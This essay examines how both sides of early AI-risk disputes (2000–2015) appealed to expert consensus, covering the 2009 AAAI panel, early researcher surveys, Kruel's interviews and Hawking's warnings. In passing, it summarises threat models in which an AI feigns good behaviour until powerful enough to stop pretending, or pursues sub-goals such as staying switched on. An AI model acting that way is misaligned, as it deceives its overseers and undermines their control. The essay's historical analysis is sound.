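# Appeals to Expert Consensus in Early AI Risk Disputes, and How They Aged

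## What does it mean to appeal to expert consensus about AI risk?

Since the 2000s, people who disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have also disagreed about whether AI researchers are worried about one. Both sides have appealed to expert consensus, meaning they argued that a claim is likely true because most relevant experts accept it, or can be dismissed because most reject it. The dispute is usually about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

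In the autumn of 2016, MIT Technology Review published two articles about six weeks apart that disagreed about whether experts were worried about superintelligent AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society. The fellows are elected senior researchers. His article ran under a headline to the effect that experts see no threat to humanity in superintelligent AI. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, replied that many prominent experts do see one. But Etzioni had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, while Russell and Dafoe drew on an earlier survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which researchers also judged how good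 or bad the result would be. If most researchers expect superintelligence to arrive late but still fear it, both claims are fair, because one is based on when researchers expect it and the other on what they think it will do.

### Four questions in one dispute

Early disputes about AI risk conflated at least four questions: whether human-level AI is possible, when it will come, how bad the result could be, and whether work on the danger should start now.

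The first question is whether human-level machine intelligence or superintelligence is possible, because if neither is, there is no need to ask when it will arrive or how dangerous it will be. Human-level machine intelligence is AI that can do every task, or most professions, at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some people dismiss the danger because they think nobody can build such AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell found it surprising to hear this from AI researchers themselves. Someone who accepts that such AI is possible has not yet taken a position on its timing or dangers.

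Experts' answers about when advanced AI will arrive depend on how a survey defines it, and surveys have used different definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) leaves physical work out of its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which requires a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI that couldn't do an electrician's physical work could meet this definition but not the one Grace and colleagues used.

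How bad the result could be depends on both the size of the harm and its probability. A researcher may give the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives, or the probability of catastrophe by some date, which also accounts for the possibility that superintelligence doesn't arrive by then. Someone who gives an 80 percent chance of arrival this century, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives, puts the risk from superintelligence this century at 0.8 × 0.05, or 4 percent. Quoting 5 percent as the overall risk makes little difference here, but the same mistake could inflate the figure many times over for someone who thinks arrival this century is unlikely.

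Whether to start work now depends on how long the work will take and whether it can usefully be done in advance. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the control of advanced AI, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They still wanted research to start at once because they thought a good outcome would need several decades of preparation. The next year, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that sceptics and believers disagreed about when to begin preparing, but hardly at all about when human-level AI would come. He thought the remaining disagreement depended mostly on how fast AI would improve near the human level. People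 can deal with problems as they appear if progress is gradual, but they may have no time to begin preparing if there is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems so that ability rises very fast.

Suppose a professor of computer vision named Maria were asked Etzioni's question. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it, with answers in four categories: in the next 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. Maria thinks there is a 10 percent chance within 25 years and a 50 percent chance within 45, so she correctly picks "more than 25 years". She also thinks that a 5 percent chance of disaster is intolerable and that learning to control such a system will take about 30 years. If superintelligence arrives in 45 years, that research could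 start 15 years from now and still finish in time, but if it arrives within 25 years, even research started today would finish at least five years late. She therefore supports a modest safety programme today, but her answer to Etzioni doesn't show this.

Maria has real counterparts. Russell was one of Etzioni's respondents and gave the same answer she did. Alexander's Slate Star Codex post quotes Yann LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI laboratory and was among the best-known sceptics, as saying that people should design precautions even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off. Timing still matters. If the expected date were three centuries away, Maria would have almost no case for starting this year, unless she thought the chance of an early arrival was still worth guarding against.

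### The steps of the argument

The philosopher Douglas Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats argument from expert opinion as reasonable but defeasible: a listener may accept the conclusion for now and must be ready to drop it when new information comes in. His basic version has a single expert who asserts something within the expert's own field. Adapted to a whole group, with P standing for the claim in dispute, the argument goes like this:

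1. These people are experts on this question.
2. Most of them believe P.
3. They reached P by competent means.
4. So P is likely.

Walton attaches six critical questions to his version: how credible the expert is, whether the claim lies in the expert's field, what the expert actually asserted, whether the expert is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether there is evidence for the assertion. The person making the appeal has to answer some of these questions, while others weaken the appeal only if the critic backs them with evidence. All six have come up in disputes over AI, though seldom under those names.

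An appeal to expertise can fail when the experts' skill is in a neighbouring subject. Muehlhauser pointed out in the World Economic Forum article, which opened with a survey of AI scientists, that they are experts at building practical systems but have no special training in long-range forecasting. Grace and colleagues give much the same warning about their own results. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that a person can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm and still be poor at judging trends across the whole field.

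Claims about what most experts believe are wrong more often than one might expect for a plain matter of fact. A writer may quote only a few like-minded researchers, which was Alexander's complaint about the press coverage of 2015. A writer may also report an answer to one question as an answer to another, so that "not soon" becomes "not dangerous". Such claims also depend on how much agreement a consensus requires. *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Boaz Miller's survey of the philosophical literature, describes one view on which any dissent among the experts rules out a consensus. Miller's own standard is looser. Since a large community will always contain a few dissenters, he allows a consensus where the majority view is well institutionalised and dissent is marginal. Agreement among sixty percent of a survey sample would satisfy neither standard, and much of what the disputants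 called consensus was at best a majority.

It is harder for an outsider to check whether researchers reached their agreement by competent means. They may agree because they have studied the question, or because they share an employer, a training or a reluctance to sound foolish. A later section discusses formally when agreement counts as evidence. With AI risk, a simpler worry is that many survey respondents have never looked into the matter. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with AI training or experience and found that 63 percent had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. This figure probably overstates their ignorance, since people can know the idea without the label.

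Even if every premise holds, the conclusion may be weaker than the speaker needs. Suppose most experts are competent to judge the question and believe that advanced AI will probably turn out well. That belief is compatible with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and few people would board an aircraft with those odds. Concluding that no precautions are needed requires a further premise about how much risk is acceptable, and skill in computer science gives nobody special authority over that.

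A credential argument is different from an appeal to consensus, although people often use them together. It is the claim that listeners should believe or discount a speaker because of the speaker's training, position or achievements. The technologist Ramez Naam used both in a few lines of Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He observed that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all voiced alarm, were not AI researchers, and then asked what actual AI researchers thought. His observation about the three men was correct and gives a reason to look elsewhere for evidence, but it is not evidence about what AI researchers believe or about AI itself.

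### Which experts?

AI researchers are the obvious experts to ask, but surveys have sampled different groups of them. Etzioni surveyed AAAI fellows, a small and senior group. The research group AI Impacts ran its surveys, also called ESPAI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, many of them early in their careers. Both groups know how current systems work, but someone can belong to either without having thought about human extinction.

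Safety specialists study how advanced AI might escape control or do harm, and they know the arguments on the subject better than anyone. Many chose the subject because they already feared AI, so their agreement that the danger is serious partly reflects who chose to work on it. The safety researchers in Field's study came mostly from a single fellowship programme.

Superforecasters are people with a track record of unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments, largely on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or two. It is an open question whether that skill extends to predictions about an unprecedented technology decades ahead.

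Staff at AI companies see systems before the public does, and their salaries and shares depend on those systems. That interest could lead them to play down a danger that invites regulation or to talk up a product's power. Employees' views also need to be separated from those of chief executives. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly panel of computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It found that company leaders predicted much faster progress than the panel's typical expert.

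The choice of expert group may matter less than people assume for forecasts of AI progress. On that panel, the professions gave broadly similar answers, though some groups had about 70 people, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. The choice seems to matter more for forecasts of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other threat they considered.

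People can be tempted to decide which experts count after seeing their answers. Replying to a reader in the comments on the Slate Star Codex post, Alexander objected to people who dismiss AI researchers' warnings as biased and everyone else's as ignorant, because the two rules together leave nobody to trust. A reader replied that both groups might really be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but anyone who believes it cannot appeal to any experts, including those who are unworried about AI.

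### Reading the figures

Surveys usually report a median or a mean, and neither shows whether the respondents agree. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, so at least half of respondents gave that answer or a higher one. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 64 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 16 percent. Both figures are correct, but a writer who wants to alarm readers will cite the mean.

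Two kinds of error recur in expert surveys. Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who do not. People who find the topic silly or upsetting may delete the invitation. A framing effect occurs when the wording or format of a question changes the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. They found that the second format produced later dates, but they do not know which format is more accurate.

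### Two tests

Old appeals to consensus need two separate checks. The first is whether the claim matched or predicted expert opinion. A 2015 claim that "AI researchers are not worried" should be compared with evidence of what researchers thought that year, and also with later surveys if the speaker meant that they never would be worried. The second is whether that expert opinion matched events.

A claim about expert opinion can be accurate even if the experts turn out to be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. Anyone who said at the time that experts doubted it would happen was describing them accurately, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025. One surprise is little evidence of bad forecasting, since events with an 8.6 percent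 chance do sometimes happen. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks.

The second test works better for some of the four questions than for others. Events can settle whether human-level AI is possible, by producing it, and they can show that a predicted date was wrong. They provide much less evidence about severity, since the absence of a catastrophe by late 2026 barely counts against someone who gave it a 5 percent chance this century. A good record on near-term questions does not easily transfer to this long-run question either. In the same tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the questions that had resolved and beliefs about long-run risk.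 As for whether work should have started earlier, events can show how much time there turned out to be, but how much effort it was worth spending to reduce a small chance of disaster remains a judgement about values.

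## How was expert authority used in the dispute from 2000 to 2012?

Two of the best-known early warnings about advanced AI came from outside academic AI research. Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired in April 2000. The same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer with no university degree, co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues noted that Joy had suggested regulating and restricting such technologies worldwide. They thought a treaty to do this would be hard to enforce and preferred to develop "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose benevolent motives would stay stable while it improved itself.

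Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that an AI able to do AI research about as well as people can could set off an intelligence explosion too fast for anyone to develop safety measures in time, although progress would slow if the easiest improvements ran out. An AI with goals other than human survival might use the energy and materials people need to live, without any malice towards them. It might also behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that nobody could confidently predict human-level AI within a few decades or rule it out.

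None of those steps depends on who states it, but critics often responded by questioning the speaker's credentials. Around the end of 2009, an online commenter asked Yudkowsky "where are your publications and where are your credentials". The complaint had some basis, since the institute self-published papers such as the 2010 one. But it was overstated, because Oxford University Press had published a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk in 2008.

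Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, received a similar response when it released a survey in 2011. A reader commenting on the announcement, *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey*, called the institute "a bit of a doom-mongering organisation" that used the end of the world to raise funds and polled its friends and associates. The remark about fundraising is a credential argument that has no bearing on whether the figures are right, but the remark about polling friends and associates is a good objection to the sample.

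Senior researchers made credential arguments too. In July 2009, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, in The New York Times, quoted Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who had recently led AAAI, as saying "Technologists are replacing religion". Horvitz compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. The comparison fitted enthusiasts at least as well as it fitted people who feared a disaster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, expected superhuman machines to bring long life and wealth.

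### The AAAI panel

By then Horvitz had organised the field's first formal response, the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he commissioned as AAAI president in 2008. He told The New York Times that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", because technology enthusiasts and people worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal.

AAAI lists 25 panelists, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The others included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Oren Etzioni, who polled the AAAI fellows seven years later. AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that surpass human intelligence, and to respond to concerns about losing control of such machines. It traced those concerns to the statistician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and to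 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Vinge had popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when smarter-than-human machines would bring change so rapid that the human era would end.

The panel divided into three subgroups. David McAllester, a computer scientist in Chicago, chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control, which considered the intelligence explosion. Milind Tambe's subgroup was to study disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz's dealt with ethics and law. After several months of email and phone calls, panelists met in private at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009, according to AAAI, though The New York Times gave the date as 25 February. The chairs chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. AAAI names 19 attendees, and Etzioni is not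 among them.

Wallach and Allen (2009), who both worked in machine ethics, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from that field had taken part. Machine ethics studies how to build machines that make moral decisions. The list of participants also has nobody from the Singularity Institute. The panel's members therefore knew a great deal about building AI systems, but none had spent years on the argument they were assessing.

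The New York Times reported on the meeting under a headline about worried scientists, and the article describes several worries. The researchers thought robots that could kill autonomously already existed or soon would. They asked what criminals might do with a speech synthesiser that could pass for a human, and they expected machines to destroy a widening range of jobs. But they generally discounted the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence. Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, arrived thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to be more outspoken, chiefly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

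### The interim report

Horvitz and Selman (2009) published the panel's interim findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panelists suggested telling people and organisations outside the field how unlikely these outcomes were and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". They also wanted to return attention to shorter-term problems that researchers could act on.

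The panelists still agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex computational systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Someone who feared a loss of control could have asked for much the same research. The panel also proposed work on AI that explains its reasoning and on smoother handovers of control between machines and people. It urged work on defences against malware that could learn about its victims, although Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attacks so far. The panelists were willing to prepare for this danger before it had appeared. They could have defended treating an intelligence explosion differently by pointing out that ordinary malware already existed.

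Horvitz and Selman gave almost no reasons for the scepticism. They suggested that films, popular novels and Kurzweil might have frightened the public, but this doesn't show whether the fear was mistaken. They came closest to giving a reason when they compared AI scientists with the biologists of 1975, who had faced sudden advances and an urgent decision. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists openly found its pace somewhat disappointing. That pace is a reason to expect human-level AI later rather than sooner, but it is little guide to how fast machines would improve once they could design their successors. Horvitz and Selman recommended explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable, but did not explain it themselves.

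They also attributed the opposing view to "futurists and science-fiction authors". This was accurate for some of its supporters, but AAAI's own description of the panel's task began with Good, a statistician. Someone who read only the interim report would not learn that anyone with a scientific reputation had proposed the idea.

Horvitz and Selman also reported no vote, no probabilities and no list of the writings the panelists had reviewed. They gave no dates for human-level AI, although one subgroup had timing in its title. They called the radical outcomes unlikely, yet some panelists wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, and the chairs expected such work to improve understanding of how likely one was. A group can reasonably doubt a vague idea, but it is harder to see how it could be confident enough to launch a campaign to reassure the public about an idea that some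 of its own members thought needed a better definition.

They also did not record any dissent, although there was some. In *The Singularity* (2009), Lance Fortnow reported a conversation with McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on this question. McAllester would not commit to a date but said the singularity could come within a couple of decades and "will definitely happen eventually". He expected that computers would first become easy for people to converse with, and that a computer would then repeatedly build a better version of itself. Fortnow, a complexity theorist, disagreed because he believed that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do.

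McAllester's view is compatible with the report. The word "overall" allows for a minority who disagreed, and a person can expect an intelligence explosion without expecting to lose control of it. Selman later described the general mood similarly in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*. The report was probably right about most panelists, but it was much weaker evidence about AI researchers in general, because Horvitz and AAAI had picked the 25 panelists and nobody had polled the rest of the field on the same questions.

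The panel's final report seems never to have appeared. Horvitz and Selman wrote in August 2009 that it "has not yet been issued", and The New York Times had expected one before the end of that year. Springer reprinted the chairs' report in a 2012 book, still under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). In 2026, AAAI's page on the panel offered only the chairs' report and some conference slides. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the long-running project of that name back to the panel.

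People nevertheless cited the interim report as the field's verdict. Robin Hanson, an economist who had argued with Yudkowsky about AI for years, asked him online how he explained why world-class AI experts disagreed with him. Yudkowsky replied that they were eminent scientists from outside his own field, that he had no evidence they had made more than a snap judgement, and that they should give their reasons. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky had never put his own main arguments into a compact paper for a standard journal, and had not contacted any of the panelists to ask for theirs. In June 2011 Hanson cited the panel in a live debate with Yudkowsky, according to a listener's notes in *Hanson debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*.

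Yudkowsky was right that the report contained no argument he could answer. Hanson also had a point, because experts often have good reasons they do not write down, and a conclusion that 25 capable researchers reached after months of discussion deserves some weight. How much weight depends on whether they considered the strongest version of the argument, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could tell from the report.

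### The worried side's own authorities

People who feared advanced AI also relied on well-known names, most often Good's. Yudkowsky and colleagues opened their 2010 paper with his 1965 proposal, and Salamon and Bostrom introduced it in the first few lines of *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011). Good had been a wartime codebreaker alongside Alan Turing, which made him a respectable source for an idea that critics associated with novels. But he had called his article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", and one statistician's speculation in 1965 was not evidence of what AI researchers thought 45 years later. One reader later complained that the only defence he had seen for a disputed use of "intelligence explosion" amounted to "I . J .Good said so, and we should defer to him". Yudkowsky and colleagues, however, did argue for the idea after crediting Good with it.

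They also appealed to a consensus, writing that the "predominant view in the AI field" was that software, not hardware, was holding back powerful AI. They cited no survey for this. The claim mattered to their case because, if software came last, there might already be enough hardware to run many copies of the first capable system at high speed.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute wrote a chapter in 2011 and 2012 and posted drafts online for criticism. The drafts and the responses to them show in more detail how such claims took shape. In *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion*, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), described trying to compress an entire field into a paragraph or even a sentence "with the perfect 2-8 citations". Alexander Kruel, a frequent critic of the institute who posted as XiXiDu, replied that a citation is useful only if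 the cited work supports the claim. He warned that if that work merely cites another one on a loosely related subject, the claim may have no foundation.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* opened by stating that humans may create human-level AI this century, citing five works. Two were small surveys of conference participants. Two others were a paper by Bostrom on the ethics of advanced AI and a thesis by the AI researcher Shane Legg, both of whom already took the possibility seriously. The fifth was a book whose contributors had given a median date of 2085, according to a reader of the Sandberg and Bostrom announcement. These sources were enough to support the claim that human-level AI may arrive this century, but a newcomer could have taken the five citations as evidence of a broad scientific consensus.

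In December 2011, Muehlhauser, again as lukeprog (2011), moved the five citations into a note in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* and left the sentence otherwise almost unchanged. A reader called lessdazed objected that it "says so little" and proposed starting it with "Many experts believe". This would have turned a cautious claim about AI into a claim about experts, supported by a few dozen people who had chosen to attend conferences on the subject. Muehlhauser and Salamon did not adopt the change, and the chapter published in 2012 still begins with what humans may create this century.

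The second draft also contained a stronger warning about expert opinion than the panel's critics usually gave. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that formal methods of collecting expert estimates had not proven useful for long-term forecasting, and that experts often did little better than chance. They proposed estimating the time until human-level AI from other evidence, such as trends in hardware and data. This was consistent as long as they used the surveys only to show that some informed people took human-level AI seriously, and not as evidence for a date.

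One newcomer to the subject, commenting on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, could not see how the paper got from its list of considerations to "a significant probability that AI will be created this century". Another commenter asked for a full probability distribution in place of the word "significant". Readers of the first draft had objected to its appeal to scientists who foresaw important developments, including Leo Szilard on the nuclear chain reaction and Svante Arrhenius on global warming. Muehlhauser and Salamon had named them to show that people can sometimes reason well about the future. A reader answered that anyone could find a few successes among a large number of forgotten failures.

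The finished chapter and the panel's interim report both appeared in Springer's *The Singularity Hypothesis*. Its editors put the report in a part on scepticism and printed replies to it by Vinge and the AI researcher Itamar Arel.

### The first surveys

The two surveys in Muehlhauser and Salamon's note were among the first attempts to poll experts rather than cite individual ones. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009, a few weeks after the Asilomar meeting. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

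The organisers asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, solving problems like a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. The term "Turing test" was ambiguous, and when participants asked about it, the organisers steered them towards an hour-long version because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one.

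The respondents were far from a consensus on danger. Goertzel and colleagues asked for the probability of an outcome bad for humanity if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of the 21 put it above 60 percent in all three cases, while others gave much lower figures. Some worried more about the AI and others about the people who would control it. These answers differed from the comfort that Horvitz and Selman described, but the two groups had little in common. AI Impacts pointed out that people who attend a conference on building human-level AI are likely to think that it is possible and fairly near.

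An older poll shows how much the choice of group mattered. Goertzel and colleagues mention a 2006 survey of academic AI researchers at AI@50, the field's fiftieth-anniversary conference. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent answered "never", so at most 18 percent can have expected it within 50 years. Goertzel and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their results broadly agreed with this poll, and that all the surveys showed significant numbers of informed people expecting human-level AI around mid-century. The AI@50 figures fit that description poorly. The wording may explain part of the difference, since simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a harder test than holding a conversation. Their journal article, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011),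 drew the more defensible conclusion that the possibility deserved serious consideration.

The second survey took place at a Future of Humanity Institute conference in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41 percent. They defined human-level machine intelligence as AI that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those needing scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance of it arriving by 2028, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2150. Two respondents' answers implied that it would never arrive.

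Sandberg and Bostrom also asked each person to divide 100 percent among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, which included existential catastrophe. The answers clustered at the two ends, but many individuals gave strong weight to both extremes, so the split was not simply between optimists and pessimists. This would have been easy to miss if the researchers had asked only whether people were worried.

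Eight of the respondents worked in AI or robotics, eight in other computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The survey found no significant differences between the fields on how good or bad the outcome would be, but with groups this small it could have detected only very large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that they had polled an "already self-selected group", that some people from the same visiting groups probably shared views, and that readers should treat the results very cautiously. The survey also asked whether IBM's Watson computer would beat the human champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! the next month. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5 percent chance, and it won, but one success at those odds is almost no evidence of how reliable anyone's forecast for 2050 is.

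### Interviews and endorsements

Starting in 2011, Kruel wrote to researchers outside these circles to find out what they thought, and he eventually interviewed 37 people. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) includes 27 of them in a dataset of usable predictions: 10 researchers on artificial general intelligence, 13 other AI researchers and four people from elsewhere. Kruel put similar questions to readers of Less Wrong, the forum where Muehlhauser posted his drafts. He wrote in his *Survey* that the answers would help show how effectively people were communicating the risks.

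One of his questions asked for the chance of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", by which he meant AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved to be safe. The answers assumed that someone had built such a system, so respondents who gave a low number were quite confident that it would not cause extinction. Many answers were very low. Brandon Rohrer answered less than 1 percent and Tim Finin 0.001, while Pat Hayes replied "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Pei Wang thought it made little sense to speak of a probability. Michael Dyer regarded the loss of human dominance as certain and thought that humans would survive only if their "robot masters" kept some of them around. A question about extinction alone could miss part of such an answer, since a permanent loss of control is an existential risk even if people survive it.

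AI Impacts concluded that most of Kruel's respondents found extinction implausible. Their doubts were not based on a belief that human-level AI was far away. Among the 20 who gave complete answers about timing, the median date for a 50 percent chance was 2035, five years earlier than the Turing test date at AGI-09 and 15 years earlier than the date in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey. The dates are not strictly comparable, because Kruel asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, without the social skills that Sandberg and Bostrom required. He also chose whom to approach, and nearly half of the interviewees did not give a full set of dates. Still, his interviews are better evidence than the panel's report that many AI researchers of the time dismissed the danger, because they show who held that view and, in some cases, include their numbers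 and reasons.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the lack of expert support in an argument about where to give money. In May 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. Most of it dealt with the institute's arguments, including whether people would build advanced AI as a tool that offers information or as an agent that acts on its own. But he also counted the institute's lack of impressive endorsements against it. He thought that claims with such enormous implications, if well argued, should have won over more respected people.

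This is a more careful use of authority than asking whether Yudkowsky has a degree, because it treats the reactions of capable people as evidence about the quality of an argument. It works only if those people have examined the argument and would say so if it persuaded them. The AAAI panel had at least discussed an intelligence explosion for months and remained mostly sceptical, which supports Karnofsky. But the institute had done little to present its case to AI researchers in the form they normally read, as Hanson had complained, so it may have lacked some support because researchers had not seen its case. In a later review, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, GiveWell was still considering how far mainstream computer scientists had engaged with the subject. It paused most of that investigation when it heard that a conference on the topic was about to take place.

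## What happened when Hawking, Musk and Gates spoke up in 2014 and 2015?

In 2012 Karnofsky had counted the Singularity Institute's lack of impressive endorsements against it. Within three years, three of the most famous people in science and technology, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, had voiced similar fears to the institute's. In May 2014 Hawking used a new Hollywood film to warn about AI in an article for The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. He wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned how to avoid the risks. He thought the world was treating AI roughly as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and people had just told them to call when they got here.

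Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, was blunter in an October 2014 interview at MIT, which the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) reprints in part. He guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", suggested some regulatory oversight and compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reddit users that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to take over many jobs first and to become dangerous a few decades later. VentureBeat pointed out that Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research, had recently dismissed doomsday scenarios as "science fiction".

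Critics soon replied that none of the three was an AI researcher. By April 2015 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had joined them in warning about AI, and a writer from a university AI laboratory complained in TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) about "yet another tech pioneer with no connection to artificial intelligence". In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) studied the prestigious people who warned about AI between 2014 and 2018 and also found their knowledge of the subject questionable.

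Hawking wrote the article in The Independent with Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The headline named only Hawking, so people who dismissed the article as a physicist's opinion probably didn't notice that they were also dismissing an AI professor.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Tegmark was also president of the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. In early January 2015 it held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for about 70 people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz and Bart Selman, the co-chairs of the 2009 AAAI panel, among the scientific organisers. The three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before, were also organisers. Unlike the AAAI panel, this meeting included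 people who had spent years arguing that AI could be dangerous, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

Selman spoke alongside Bostrom and Musk in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. In his slides, he recalled that the 2009 panelists had favoured careful study without urgent action and found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change in sentiment "among a good fraction of AI researchers" because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

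The main reason Selman gave was that machine perception was finally starting to work. For decades researchers had built methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that the system would get information about its surroundings from elsewhere. Robots could not really see or hear, and Selman described Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, as having driven around "blind". Once a system could recognise objects and speech, researchers could feed its output into those existing methods. Selman also cited deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to succeed. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were now investing on a scale new to the field.

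Selman noted in passing that researchers had not anticipated the success of deep learning and that many had moved away from neural networks. This weakens the one reason he and Horvitz had nearly given for the panel's comfort in 2009, that AI had progressed gradually.

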